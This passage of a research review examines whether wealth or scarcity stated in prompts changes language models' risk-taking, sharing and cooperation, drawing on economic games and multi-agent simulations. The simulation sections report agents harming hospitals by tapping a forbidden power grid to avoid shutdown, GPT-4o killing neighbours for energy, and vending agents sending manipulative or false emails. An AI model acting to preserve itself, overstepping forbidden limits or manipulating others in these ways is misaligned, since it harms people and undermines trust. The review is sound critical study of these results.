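|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 | 17.5 |
| Middle-income | $500 | Achieve steady growth while managing risk | 7.8 | 40.2 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve its finances | 37.4 | 63.4 |

The rich character placed 16 bets of about $100 each across 150 sessions. The poor character's median session lasted the full 50 rounds. The poor character bet an average of $6.74 a round, or 13.5% of its starting balance, compared with 4.5% for the middle-income character.

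Dubedy explains the pattern with prospect theory, in which a poor character sees its position as a loss and gambles to escape it, while a rich one has nothing to gain from taking chances. He also allows for "stereotype completion", meaning that the model reproduces common ideas about rich and poor people. But the model may simply have followed its instructions, since the prompts told the rich character to avoid risk and the poor one to take it. Dubedy replies that the words "calculated risks" do not specify sessions 34 times as long. This is a fair point about the size of the gap, but the instructions could still explain its direction, and any comparison with a theory of wealth depends on the direction.

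Standard theory predicts no difference between the characters on two of the machines. A chooser with logarithmic utility refuses both at any level of wealth, because bets on the 50% machine only break even on average and bets on the 35% machine lose an average of 30 cents per dollar. Hanson's theory implies that poor people play safe, and the model did the reverse. This result is not evidence against his theory, because the prompt had already pushed the poor character toward risk.

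The model also responded more to its character than to the machines. The poor character's risk rating hardly changed over 50 rounds, and the average fairness rating was 60 for the machine that paid 50% of the time and 54 for the one that paid 35% of the time.

A researcher could separate the effect of wealth from that of instructions by giving each goal to each character, so that some rich characters are told to seek risk and some poor ones to avoid it, and by adding versions with no goal. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) describes part of this design, comparing prompts with and without a goal and offering a safe exit and three risky options that each lose 10% of the stake on average. Because the risky options have the same expected value, a preference among them reflects a taste for variation in payoffs. Repeating this with two starting balances would also test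 the effect of wealth.

Instructions about risk can easily hide the effect of a balance stated in the prompt. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested such instructions in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. Models bid 2.67 too little on average without an instruction and 4.71 too little when told to be risk-averse. When told to seek risk, Claude bid 8.40 too much. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) found that instructions to be more risk-averse changed GPT-5.5's chance of picking the riskier of two investments in abrupt jumps. A goal in a wealth prompt could also change choices abruptly, leaving little room for a gradual effect of money.

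### Facts that a model infers from a balance

Removing the goals would still leave a problem, because a model can infer unstated facts from a balance. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed this with prices. They told GPT-4o mini that it was a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products, at one of 11 prices from zero to twice the usual price. When they asked it to fill in missing details, a higher price raised its answers for what it had paid last time, what a competing product cost and how long the product had before it expired. Its purchases also implausibly rose with the price before falling, whereas among 991 people who took the same survey, fewer bought a product as its price rose.

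Gui and Toubia attribute this to ambiguity in the prompt. It could mean "what do customers do when someone sets the price at $6?" or "what do they do where the price happens to be $6?" Most training text is relevant to the second question, where a high price is a sign of an expensive shop or a better product.

The prompt "You have $1 million in savings" is ambiguous because a model's answers could reflect either how money changes a person or how millionaires behave. Millionaires tend to be older, better educated and more used to investing than other people, and patient people are more likely to become rich. A model that described millionaires accurately would therefore look more patient when told it was rich, even if wealth had no effect on patience.

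Adding the missing facts to the prompt helps only up to a point. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing drink, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost the same or less and never if it cost more, because the prompt had drawn their attention to a price that real shoppers often overlook. In another test, they gradually increased the number of characteristics describing each customer from 14 to 30, and the model's predictions became more accurate at first, then less accurate. A wealth prompt that lists a character's age, job, debts and health may similarly lead the model to give each of them too much weight.

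Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price is random. This reduced the average error for every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour, which may account for some of the improvement. The approach is also less suitable for measuring a model's own preferences, since an expert's forecast is a judgment about other people.

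A prompt could instead state that a computer drew the chooser's balance at random and that any participant could have received it. The model then has no reason to infer the chooser's character from their wealth, but the wealth becomes a windfall. The source of the money makes no difference in standard theory, but Inglehart's theory is about security in youth, which a windfall can't supply. Adding "you grew up rich" to the prompt would bring back all the inferences that the random draw was meant to prevent. Random assignment therefore isolates the effect of wealth but is a poor test of Inglehart's theory, though it suits Duch and Taylor's view that present conditions matter most.

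### How many answers and wordings a study needs

Suppose a model chooses a gamble in 50% of its answers when poor, and a researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 60% when it is rich. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of answers for each condition is then

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.1² ≈ 390.

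This calculation assumes independent answers, but answers to the same wording tend to be similar because some wordings favour the gamble and others the sure sum. Suppose the correlation between answers to the same wording is 0.2. If the overall rate is 50%, the rates for individual wordings have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. With m answers per wording, the researcher has to multiply the total number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.2. For 20 answers per wording, the factor is 4.8, which raises the total to about 1,860 answers over 94 wordings.

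| Answers per wording | Answers per condition | Wordings per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 |
| 5 | 700 | 140 |
| 20 | 1,860 | 94 |
| 100 | 8,070 | 81 |

Repeating the same wording soon stops helping. The researcher would need 78 wordings even with unlimited answers to each. Under the same assumption, 150 answers to a single wording provide about as much information as five independent answers.

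A more efficient design uses every wording in both conditions and changes only the balance, so that a wording's general tendency to favour the gamble cancels out. If wordings differed in no other way, about 310 answers per condition would be enough. But a wording can also affect how strongly the model responds to wealth. This effect does not cancel out, so the researcher still needs many wordings.

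A 50% starting point makes the problem worse, because a small effect of wealth would then show up near indifference, where Buchanan and Foster found choices most sensitive to presentation. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models whether they would accept sums from €0.10 to €1,000 in return for an inconvenience, and found that even minor changes to the prompt substantially altered their decisions. Translation had the largest effect. Models often demanded much more money in French, Dutch or Chinese than in English, and the gaps did not match differences in the cost of living.

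### Proposers with money in reserve

Polachek and colleagues ran the most direct test of telling a model how much money it has. They adapted a 2011 experiment in which people from villages in northeast India played the ultimatum game with pots of 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Some players had earned an average of 493 rupees in an earlier task, while others had no chance to earn any. Polachek and colleagues instead told the models in a single sentence that they had either 0 or 493 rupees in wealth. They also added a pot of 200,000 rupees and a version of the dictator game, then ran every combination of game, wealth and pot 150 times, for 3,000 answers from each of ten models.

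The instructions pointed out that a proposer earns the most by offering as little as possible. The original researchers had included this to provoke low offers, so the average offers are a poor measure of generosity. But both wealth conditions used the same text, so the comparison between them is fairer than Dubedy's.

People offered 24% of the smallest pot and 12% of the largest. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that also offered a steadily smaller share as the pot grew. Most other models' offers changed erratically. For example, Kimi K1.5 offered 19% of 2,000 rupees but about 0.5% of both 200 and 20,000.

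The next table shows how having 493 rupees changed the ultimatum offers, in percentage points of the pot. Polachek and colleagues used two versions of the prompt. Both began with a request that the model respond as if it were human, and the second repeated it at the end. The last column shows how much the repetition changed the offers.

| Model | Effect of wealth, first version | Effect of wealth, second version | Effect of repeating the request |
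|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −6.4 | −11.4 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4 | −13.2 | −16.6 | +15.0 |
| GPT-4o | −6.6 | −11.6 | +5.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | −5.3 | −3.4 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0 | +1.9 | +3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.7 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.9 | −1.8 | +7.7 |
| Kimi K1.5 | −7.9 | −21.7 | +30.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −6.3 | −1.1 | +20.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.6 | None (always offered 30%) | −6.7 |

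Nine of the ten models offered less when they had money. People offered 1.1 points more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The direction of the models' response was fairly consistent across the two wordings, but its size almost tripled for Kimi and fell nearly to zero for Opus. For five of the ten models, repeating a request that was already in the prompt changed offers clearly more than 493 rupees did. The labels of two rows are uncertain, because the paper's list of model identifiers gives GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 where the text has GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

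Standard theory can explain the lower offers through risk alone, without assuming that wealth made the models less fair. Suppose an offer of 8 out of 20 rupees is certain to be accepted, while an offer of 2 has a 70% chance. The lower offer earns the proposer slightly more on average, 12.6 rupees compared with 12. A proposer with logarithmic utility and no other money would still offer 8, because a refusal would leave them with nothing. With 493 rupees in reserve, the same proposer would offer 2 to get the higher average.

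Two comparisons would test this explanation, and Polachek and colleagues have already collected the data for both. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse, so wealth should not reduce gifts, but their regressions cover only the ultimatum game. The effect of wealth should also shrink as the pot grows, since 493 rupees is 25 times the smallest pot and 0.25% of the largest, but the published estimates average over all five pots.

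The problem Gui and Toubia describe could also explain why poor proposers offer more. The prompt doesn't give the other player's wealth, so a model with 0 rupees may assume that the other player is equally poor and offer more because that player needs the money.

The result appears to contradict Hanson, who expects richer people to favour sharing, and Inglehart's weaker prediction that secure people give up money more easily. But the experiment compares someone with nothing to someone with 493 rupees, about 40 hours' pay in those villages, and neither is rich. Morris's theory makes no prediction about the effect of an individual's balance.

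DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests that a balance may barely affect its decision. One answer included the idea that a person who already has 493 rupees might not care much and could offer 10 of the 20, but then set it aside because the 493 rupees were not part of the money to be split. People also seem to leave their existing wealth out of decisions about small bets.

### Unequal endowments in a public goods game

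In a public goods game, each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a common fund, which is then multiplied and split equally among all players. Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran the game with groups of three copies of GPT-4o mini and multiplied the fund by 1.6, so each dollar contributed returned 53 cents to every player, including the contributor. A selfish player therefore gives nothing, but the group earns the most if everyone gives everything.

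In some groups, all three players had the same endowment. In mixed groups, one had $20, one $50 and one $80, and everyone could see who had what. The table shows the average share contributed.

| Endowment | Equal groups | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 39% | 35% |
| $50 | 48% | 42% |
| $80 | 63% | 44% |

The greater generosity in the first column is an effect of higher stakes, not of wealth. The players owned nothing besides their endowments, so the $80 game is the $20 game with every amount four times as large. The Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts the same share in both games.

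The mixed groups come closer to a test of wealth, because the players differ in wealth while the game stays the same. The richest players gave a somewhat larger share than the poorest, which fits Hanson. But they gave much less than equally rich players in equal groups. They shared less when the others had less, which fits Hanson badly. Inequality aversion predicts the opposite. Someone who dislikes being ahead has more reason to give in a mixed group, because each dollar a rich player contributes narrows the gap with both of the others by a dollar.

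People in a 2016 experiment behaved similarly. Those with $20 or $50 contributed about the same in equal and mixed groups, while those with $80 contributed much less in mixed ones. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that the models reproduced the human pattern. The evidence is weak, because each equal-group average comes from 15 answers and each mixed-group average from at most ten. The drop among the $80 players is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. With so few answers, the lack of a significant change among the $20 and $50 players does not show that they behaved the same way in both settings. Poverty also could not do these players lasting harm, as it can in simulated worlds where agents run out of resources.

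### Survey answers from rich and poor countries

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* repeats Falk and colleagues' global survey of risk-taking, patience and other preferences with eight language models. Each model answered as about 70,000 of the original respondents from 74 countries. The prompts were in local languages and gave each person's age, gender, region and country, but not their income.

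The models' answers matched individuals' answers modestly well and reflected many of the differences by age, gender and cognitive ability. Within almost every country, the models' predictions for risk-taking and patience correlated positively with people's actual answers. The models matched country averages much less well. Country was the main indication of wealth in these prompts, so the models apparently do not reliably infer preferences from national prosperity.

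The accuracy of the country averages also varied with economic development, so a researcher who uses simulated respondents to compare rich and poor countries could mistake larger errors in one group for a real gap between the two. Differences between languages could also create a false gap, given what *Cash or Comfort?* found about translation.

In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), six models predicted the life satisfaction of World Values Survey respondents from profiles that placed each household in one of ten income groups. All six predicted higher average satisfaction for people with higher incomes, as in the real data. Real respondents' satisfaction varied most in the lowest income group, so a single "poor" persona leaves out much of what distinguishes poor people from one another.

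However, satisfaction differs from preference, so a model that associates poverty with lower satisfaction may still choose the same lottery for poor people as for rich people. Song and colleagues included income in their lottery prompts, but always alongside other characteristics, so their estimates do not isolate its effect.

If simulated respondents are accurate, they should also reproduce the link between wealth and patience found in the human surveys. This result would be evidence about people, and it would be as ambiguous a test of Hanson's theory as the surveys are.

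### Whole eras and worlds of plenty

No published study appears to have described an entire economic era or a post-scarcity world to a language model and then measured these preferences, so the era theories remain untested in their original form.

The closest work is *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, in which González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja build "synthetic cultural agents" and run classic behavioural experiments on them. These agents are models that represent people from outside the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies where most experiments take place. Such an agent differs from a Western respondent in language, religion, kinship and much else besides livelihood, so different choices would not show that foraging or farming was the cause.

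Such results are hard to interpret because a model's answer could come from something it has read. For example, a model playing a Hadza forager might offer half in the ultimatum game because popular accounts describe foragers as generous sharers, or about a third because that is what Henrich and colleagues reported. The first offer would seem to support Hanson and Morris, and the second to contradict them.

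A better experiment would describe living conditions without describing values. The prompt could explain how people get food, how much an extra day's work brings in, whether food keeps, and how often raiders or famine threaten. It should not call the community egalitarian or hard-working, because that would dictate the answer, as Dubedy's goals did. The character's own possessions should also stay the same, so that personal wealth does not affect the comparison between societies. Combining three ways of life with two levels of plenty gives six conditions. These would need about 11,000 answers per model for each preference, based on the earlier calculation with 20 answers per wording.

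The standard tasks are also harder to use when the prompt describes a world without scarcity, because they depend on money being worth having. If anyone can have any goods they like, $10 is worthless, and giving half of it away is no sacrifice. Researchers would have to use things that stay scarce even then, such as a seat in a small concert hall, another person's attention or the deciding vote in a group. The models would also have little factual text to draw on, because most writing about such worlds is fiction, in which the writer decides how abundance changes people.

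## Simulated worlds in which agents run short

A model given a wealth prompt reads that it is poor and answers once. In a simulation, the model acts as an agent over many turns. Each turn, it reads a description of its situation and picks an action, and a program works out the consequences and describes the new situation. An agent that uses up its stores in turn 3 has less in turn 4, and other agents may have taken the rest. The agent still reads about the shortage in words, but its own choices have helped cause it.

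Simulated worlds are closer to how people experience scarcity, because agents can save, bargain or retaliate, and their mistakes have consequences within the game. But the researcher loses some control. Two models that start with equal stores can be in very different positions by turn 5, so their later choices are no longer made in the same situation. The agents also react to one another, so a run with four agents and 13 turns is closer to one independent observation than to 52. Several of these studies have only five or ten runs of each model in each condition.

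### A changed preference or a changed constraint

Suppose five people fish in a lake and each needs 7 tons a month. The fish they leave double by the next month, up to the lake's capacity. In a lake that holds 100 tons, they catch 35 and the remaining 65 grow back to 100, so they can continue forever. In a lake that holds 56 tons, the same catch leaves 21, which grow to 42. The next catch leaves 7, which grow to 14, too few to feed the five in the third month. A researcher who counted only collapses would conclude that the people at the small lake were greedier, although both groups had the same preferences and differed only in how much fish their lake could hold.

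An agent's preferences have changed if it chooses differently when the options and their consequences are the same, for example because it cares less about a neighbour's hunger than before. Poorer reasoning can also look like a change of values. The fishers on the small lake have to notice the decline, work out a catch that the lake can sustain and agree on who goes without, and they may fail at this even if their preferences haven't changed.

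### Harming people to stay powered

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) told four copies of a model to survive for 13 turns. Each agent loses one unit of power per turn and shuts down at zero. It can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or take 10 from a forbidden grid that, according to the prompt, supplies hospitals and homes. It can also move between rooms, talk, invite others to meet, wait, or give power to another agent.

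The four agents and the shared battery each start with 30 units of power in the abundant condition, 15 in the moderate one and 10 in the scarce one. The researchers calculate that an agent needs 12.5 units to survive, so only agents in the scarce condition need extra power. Each of them is 2.5 units short, and the battery's 10 units are exactly enough for all four. The table shows how often the four agents together used the forbidden grid, averaged over ten runs.

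| Model | Abundant | Moderate | Scarce | Agents surviving when scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 98% |
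| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |

The paper's introduction mentions up to 36 violations per run "even under abundant resource conditions", but 36.0 is Gemini 2.0 Flash's average under scarcity. The highest average under abundance is 26.6, for o4-mini, which is still high given that no agent in that condition needed extra power.

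Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that scarcity makes many models behave less ethically. Five of the eleven models changed their use of the grid significantly with resources. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average use rose by 11.3 between abundance and scarcity, but 9.6 of that came between the abundant and moderate conditions, when everyone still had enough to survive, so actual shortage explains little of the increase. Under scarcity, one use per agent would have saved the whole group, yet Gemini's agents averaged nine each.

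The models may have cared less about harming people, but they may also have misjudged how much power they needed or wanted a safety margin. The wording also differed, because the prompt warns of a "personal crisis" when an agent's power falls below 5 units, and agents that start with 30 never get this warning. Wording had a large effect in this simulation. When Mohammadi and Yavari added short statements about guilt and social connection to the prompt, Gemini's average under scarcity fell from 36.0 to 8.5, well below its average under abundance with the original prompt.

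Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the best-behaved models, almost never used the grid, but under scarcity more than half of its agents shut down beside a battery that could have kept them all running. This looks like poor planning rather than a preference for self-sacrifice.

### Killing for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave their agents no goal. They adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programmed agents compete for food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gains 50 when it finds food. It dies if it runs out of energy. It can give energy to others nearby, use 150 units to create offspring, or kill another agent and take its energy.

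When food was plentiful, copies of GPT-4o mini multiplied rapidly, although their prompt contained no instruction to reproduce. In a larger simulation that also allowed sharing and attacks, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

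These trials don't show that hunger changed GPT-4o's preferences, because they differ from the larger simulation in the number of agents and their starting energy as well as the food supply. A lack of other options could also explain the attacks. Where food is plentiful, an agent can walk to it, but in a world without food, it can only get more energy from its neighbour. Killing the neighbour only postpones death, from about turn 20 to about turn 40 if the agent stays still.

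Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt reduced GPT-4o's attack rate from 83.3% to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami argue from this drop that the attacks were not just strategic play, and they describe them as evidence of a genuine survival instinct. That is hard to accept, because an instinct strong enough to kill for should not depend on one sentence. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so the drop was probably from five attacks to one. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either prompt.

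In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure, and in one version the route crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o complied 100% of the time when the route was safe but only 33% of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the poison every time, so the assigned task outweighed survival for these models.

Some models act to stay alive when the prompt says they can die and gives them no other goal. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models learn this behaviour from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. That would explain the behaviour without assuming a survival instinct.

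### Emails from sellers with little stock

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, several models (usually four) each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a year. Each starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock and tries to make a profit. The models can also trade with one another and send emails. The simulation was not designed to provoke bad behaviour. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,583 of these emails from 20 runs with 13 models. They classified 12.6% as "misaligned", meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices.

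Agents whose stock was in the lowest quarter for their run were more likely to send such emails, with an odds ratio of 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. If 12% of emails from well-stocked agents were misaligned, an odds ratio of 1.58 would mean about 18% for low-stock agents, with a confidence interval from about 13% to 24%.

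Identifying manipulation requires judgment, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the main classifications, while a program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. Li and colleagues then repeated the process with two other models as judges.

| Judge | Odds ratio for low stock | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.36 | 0.94 to 1.97 |
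| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.31 | 0.90 to 1.92 |
| Only emails that all three flagged | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.70 |

All four estimates are above 1, but only the first interval excludes 1. The effect remained significant when Li and colleagues counted emails that at least two judges had flagged.

In an exploratory analysis, low stock had an odds ratio of 8.61 for manipulation, with a very wide interval from 2.60 to 39.15, and only 1.07 for false claims. The choice of judge matters especially here because the judges differed most in how they interpreted manipulation. Their instructions define it to include "artificial urgency", but a seller who has run out of stock has real reasons to sound urgent. A judge that sees only the email could mistake real urgency for manipulation, and would do so most often when stock is low.

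If the effect is real, it could have several explanations. Li and colleagues say they cannot tell whether agents mislead others to obtain goods or fail to check their facts under pressure. The exploratory analysis slightly supports the first explanation, since careless checking should have produced more false claims. Neither explanation requires a change in values, because an agent with empty shelves has more to gain from pressuring a supplier than one with full shelves. Falling income had no detectable effect on misaligned emails, but only 196 emails had enough data to test this.

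### Shared lakes and reserves

GovSim, introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), is the best-known simulation of a shared resource. Five copies of a model share a lake of up to 100 tons of fish, or an equivalent pasture or river, for 12 months. The agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The stock doubles each month, so the group can take 50 tons from a full lake and it will still refill. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

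Most models available in 2024 failed to sustain the resource. GPT-4o preserved it to the end in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, while smaller models often exhausted it in the first month. Piatti and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to poor foresight. Agents did better when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. But that question appeals to morality as well as helping with planning, so the improvement doesn't show whether the agents lacked foresight or moral motivation.

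In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), five of the six models in the main results, including GPT-5 and o3, preserved a shared pool of money in every run when all four agents had equal power. GPT-4o also succeeded every time, compared with about half the time in GovSim, so the better results must be at least partly due to an easier game. Taking $3 from Borah's pool earns an agent $1, but leaving it there earns each of the four agents 75 cents immediately. An agent gives up only 25 cents by leaving the $3 in, whereas in GovSim a fish left in the lake earns nothing that month.

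*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating scarcity. Four copies of a model act as electricity users who draw on a shared reserve at night. The researchers kept demand and the decision procedure fixed and changed only how quickly the reserve refilled. GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand was no greater than its maximum refill rate, and drained it when demand was greater.

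Tighter constraints can explain this result without any change in behaviour, because the same requests would have been harmless with a faster refill. In the scarcest condition, demand was 1.2 times the maximum refill rate, and the agents' requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times that rate. On average, the agents asked for about what they needed, although the three models ranged from 1.04 to 1.48.

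However, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish users would have preserved the reserve if their discount factor had been 0.95 per round. They conclude that the agents, which drained it, behaved like impatient optimisers. But agents that never worked out how the reserve refills would have drained it too, just as poor problem-solving looked like impatience in Cook and colleagues' job search. The agents could have drained the reserve without scarcity changing their preferences, but the experiment can't distinguish impatience from poor planning.

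### Changing resources and reasoning separately

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, went furthest in separating these explanations. Five agents shared a GovSim-style fishery for 12 rounds, and each needed 7 units per round. They could also propose and vote on laws written as short computer programs. A law could limit catches, redistribute savings or expel a member. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, played in three versions of the fishery.

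In the abundant lake, the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% with them, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In a lake that could only just feed everyone, the rate was 5% with or without laws. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell to 56, so it could sustain a catch of only 28 units when the agents needed 35. The rates were 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

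Rehm then changed one thing at a time in the harshest lake. Giving the group a shared treasury of 100 units raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, though the agents still had to pass a law to distribute the units. Proposals to expel members almost disappeared, and all five members survived in ten of the eleven successful runs. The agents had therefore proposed expulsions largely because of the shortage, not because of a general taste for harshness.

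In another version, Rehm left the resources unchanged and let the models reason at length. The success rate again rose to 27.5%, but every successful group had removed members. Poor reasoning therefore seems to explain some of the original failures. The evidence isn't conclusive, because extended reasoning can also change which outcome a model favours.

To study the votes themselves, Rehm showed models the same expulsion law many times and changed only the accompanying information. One sentence could raise a model's willingness to vote for its own removal from 2.5% to 91%. In a separate test, a law passed 8% of the time when a preview named the person it would remove, and 55% when the removal would happen later. Resources caused neither difference, but wording did matter more under scarcity. Approval rates for five versions of the self-removal question differed by at most 9 percentage points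 under abundance, but by almost 90 under the harshest scarcity.

Rehm's design separates the effects of resources and reasoning fairly well, but it doesn't show whether the agents' preferences changed. Voting to expel someone has different consequences in a full lake and a dying one, so a voter with fixed values could reasonably vote differently. A better test would pause both games after several rounds and offer the agents the same side choice, such as how to split a prize that has no use in the game. If agents from the dying lake shared less, tighter constraints could not explain it. The researcher would still have to check that a gloomy game history had not affected the answer the way Zheng's unhappy pictures affected investments.

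### Sharing and hierarchy

Hanson expects richer people to share more. Rehm's treasury result is some evidence for this, since groups with savings rarely proposed expulsions, although only ten of the 40 groups kept all five members alive. But standard economics predicts the same result, because nobody can redistribute an empty treasury. Mohammadi and Yavari's agents almost never gave power away, even when each had more than twice what it needed. This is only weak evidence against Hanson, because no agent in that condition needed help.

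Hanson's later account predicts that a frightened band will stop deciding things together, rely on its members' own strength and suspect disloyalty. GPT-4o's attacks on a starving neighbour fit this, but Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its last energy in the same situation. In Rehm's fishery, 16.9% of all proposals named a member to expel, but only 1.6% of those passed. The agents did look after themselves, though. Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own expulsion laws 85% of the time when the preview named someone else and 3% of the time when it named Qwen's own agent.

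Fishing from a wild lake is foraging in Morris's terms, so he would expect the fishers to value equality. The catches in GovSim were very equal, but copies of one model with identical instructions tend to take similar amounts whatever they value. Llama 3 70B scored 90.7 out of 100 for equality while emptying every resource in the first month.

There is even less evidence on hierarchy, because researchers have mostly imposed it. Borah let one agent act last, either as a "boss" with the same withdrawal limit as the others or as a "king" with no limit. Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool survived was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal power, and 72.7% lower with a king. As king, GPT-4o mini took 96% of what the others had left in the pool, although it had correctly answered every test question about sustainable withdrawals. The experiment shows how some models use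 power, but the other agents could not reject the boss or king, and the pool started full.

Rehm also gave the harshest lake a dictator who could pass laws without a vote. The success rate rose to 15%, not a significant improvement. Rehm reports that Faulkner and colleagues let agents in the same fishery elect a leader, who could only guide discussion. Testing Hanson's claim that poverty makes people accept rank would require a different experiment, in which agents in both a full lake and a failing one vote on whether to give one member control over everyone's catch. The researcher would also have to make a leader no more useful in the failing lake than in the full one, since agents might otherwise choose one for practical reasons.

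## Telling a model's own disposition from role-play and recall

When Polachek and colleagues told ten models that they had 493 rupees in reserve, nine of them offered less in the ultimatum game. At least four processes could produce such a change. The model's own disposition may respond to wealth. The model may be playing a rich or poor character based on its training data. It may be recalling a known experiment or giving the result the researcher seems to expect. Or it may be following a hint in the prompt, as GPT-4.1 probably did when the characters it played in a slot-machine game came with instructions about risk.

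Repeating the same prompt can't separate these explanations, because all four predict the same answers. The researcher has to change something besides the balance.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own disposition responds to wealth | The model chooses as itself in several unrelated tasks | The effect appears in all of them |
| The model plays a rich or poor person | "You are an AI system with $40" against "You are a person with $40" | The effect appears only for the person |
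| The model recalls a study or guesses its aim | A famous game against an unfamiliar one with the same payoffs | The effect fades in the unfamiliar game |
| The model obeys a hint | Wealth given to the chooser against wealth given to a bystander | The effect appears in both |

Each comparison has a weakness. An AI system with $40 has no rent to pay, so the effect may vanish because the money is useless to it. A researcher can give the money a use, for example by making the model buy information for a task that ends when the account is empty. Choosing "as itself" also involves some role-play, because the assistant is partly a character that developers train the model to play.

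A disguised version of a familiar game has to keep the original relationship between the players, which Cook and colleagues' currency trade did not. Two neighbours dividing the hours of a shared water pump would be a better disguise. To test whether a model is guessing the study's aim, the researcher can add a sentence saying that the study expects rich players to give more, and reverse that sentence in half of the prompts. However, a model that simply obeys hints would also follow the sentence, so this check can't distinguish the two.

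The bystander works best in choices about risk. If the chooser always has $500 and the stranger beside them has either $5 or $5 million, the stranger's money gives the chooser no reason to change a bet. A model that bets more beside the millionaire is responding to talk of wealth. In a sharing game, the bystander must not be the recipient, because a recipient's poverty is a good reason to give.

### How much one word can do

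Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, measured how a single adjective in the prompt changed a model's giving. Llama 3.1 8B gave away 46.4% of $100 when the prompt called it a decision maker, 49.1% when it was a "generous" one and 22.1% when it was a "selfish" one. Words such as "struggling" or "privileged" in a wealth prompt could have similar effects, so stating only the balance is safer.

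Small differences in wording can matter too. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B chose between a sure 50 tokens and a gamble with even chances of a prize of varying size or nothing. Without further instructions, it began to gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens. Calling the model "barely risky" in the prompt didn't change this, but calling it "slightly risky" made it gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens.

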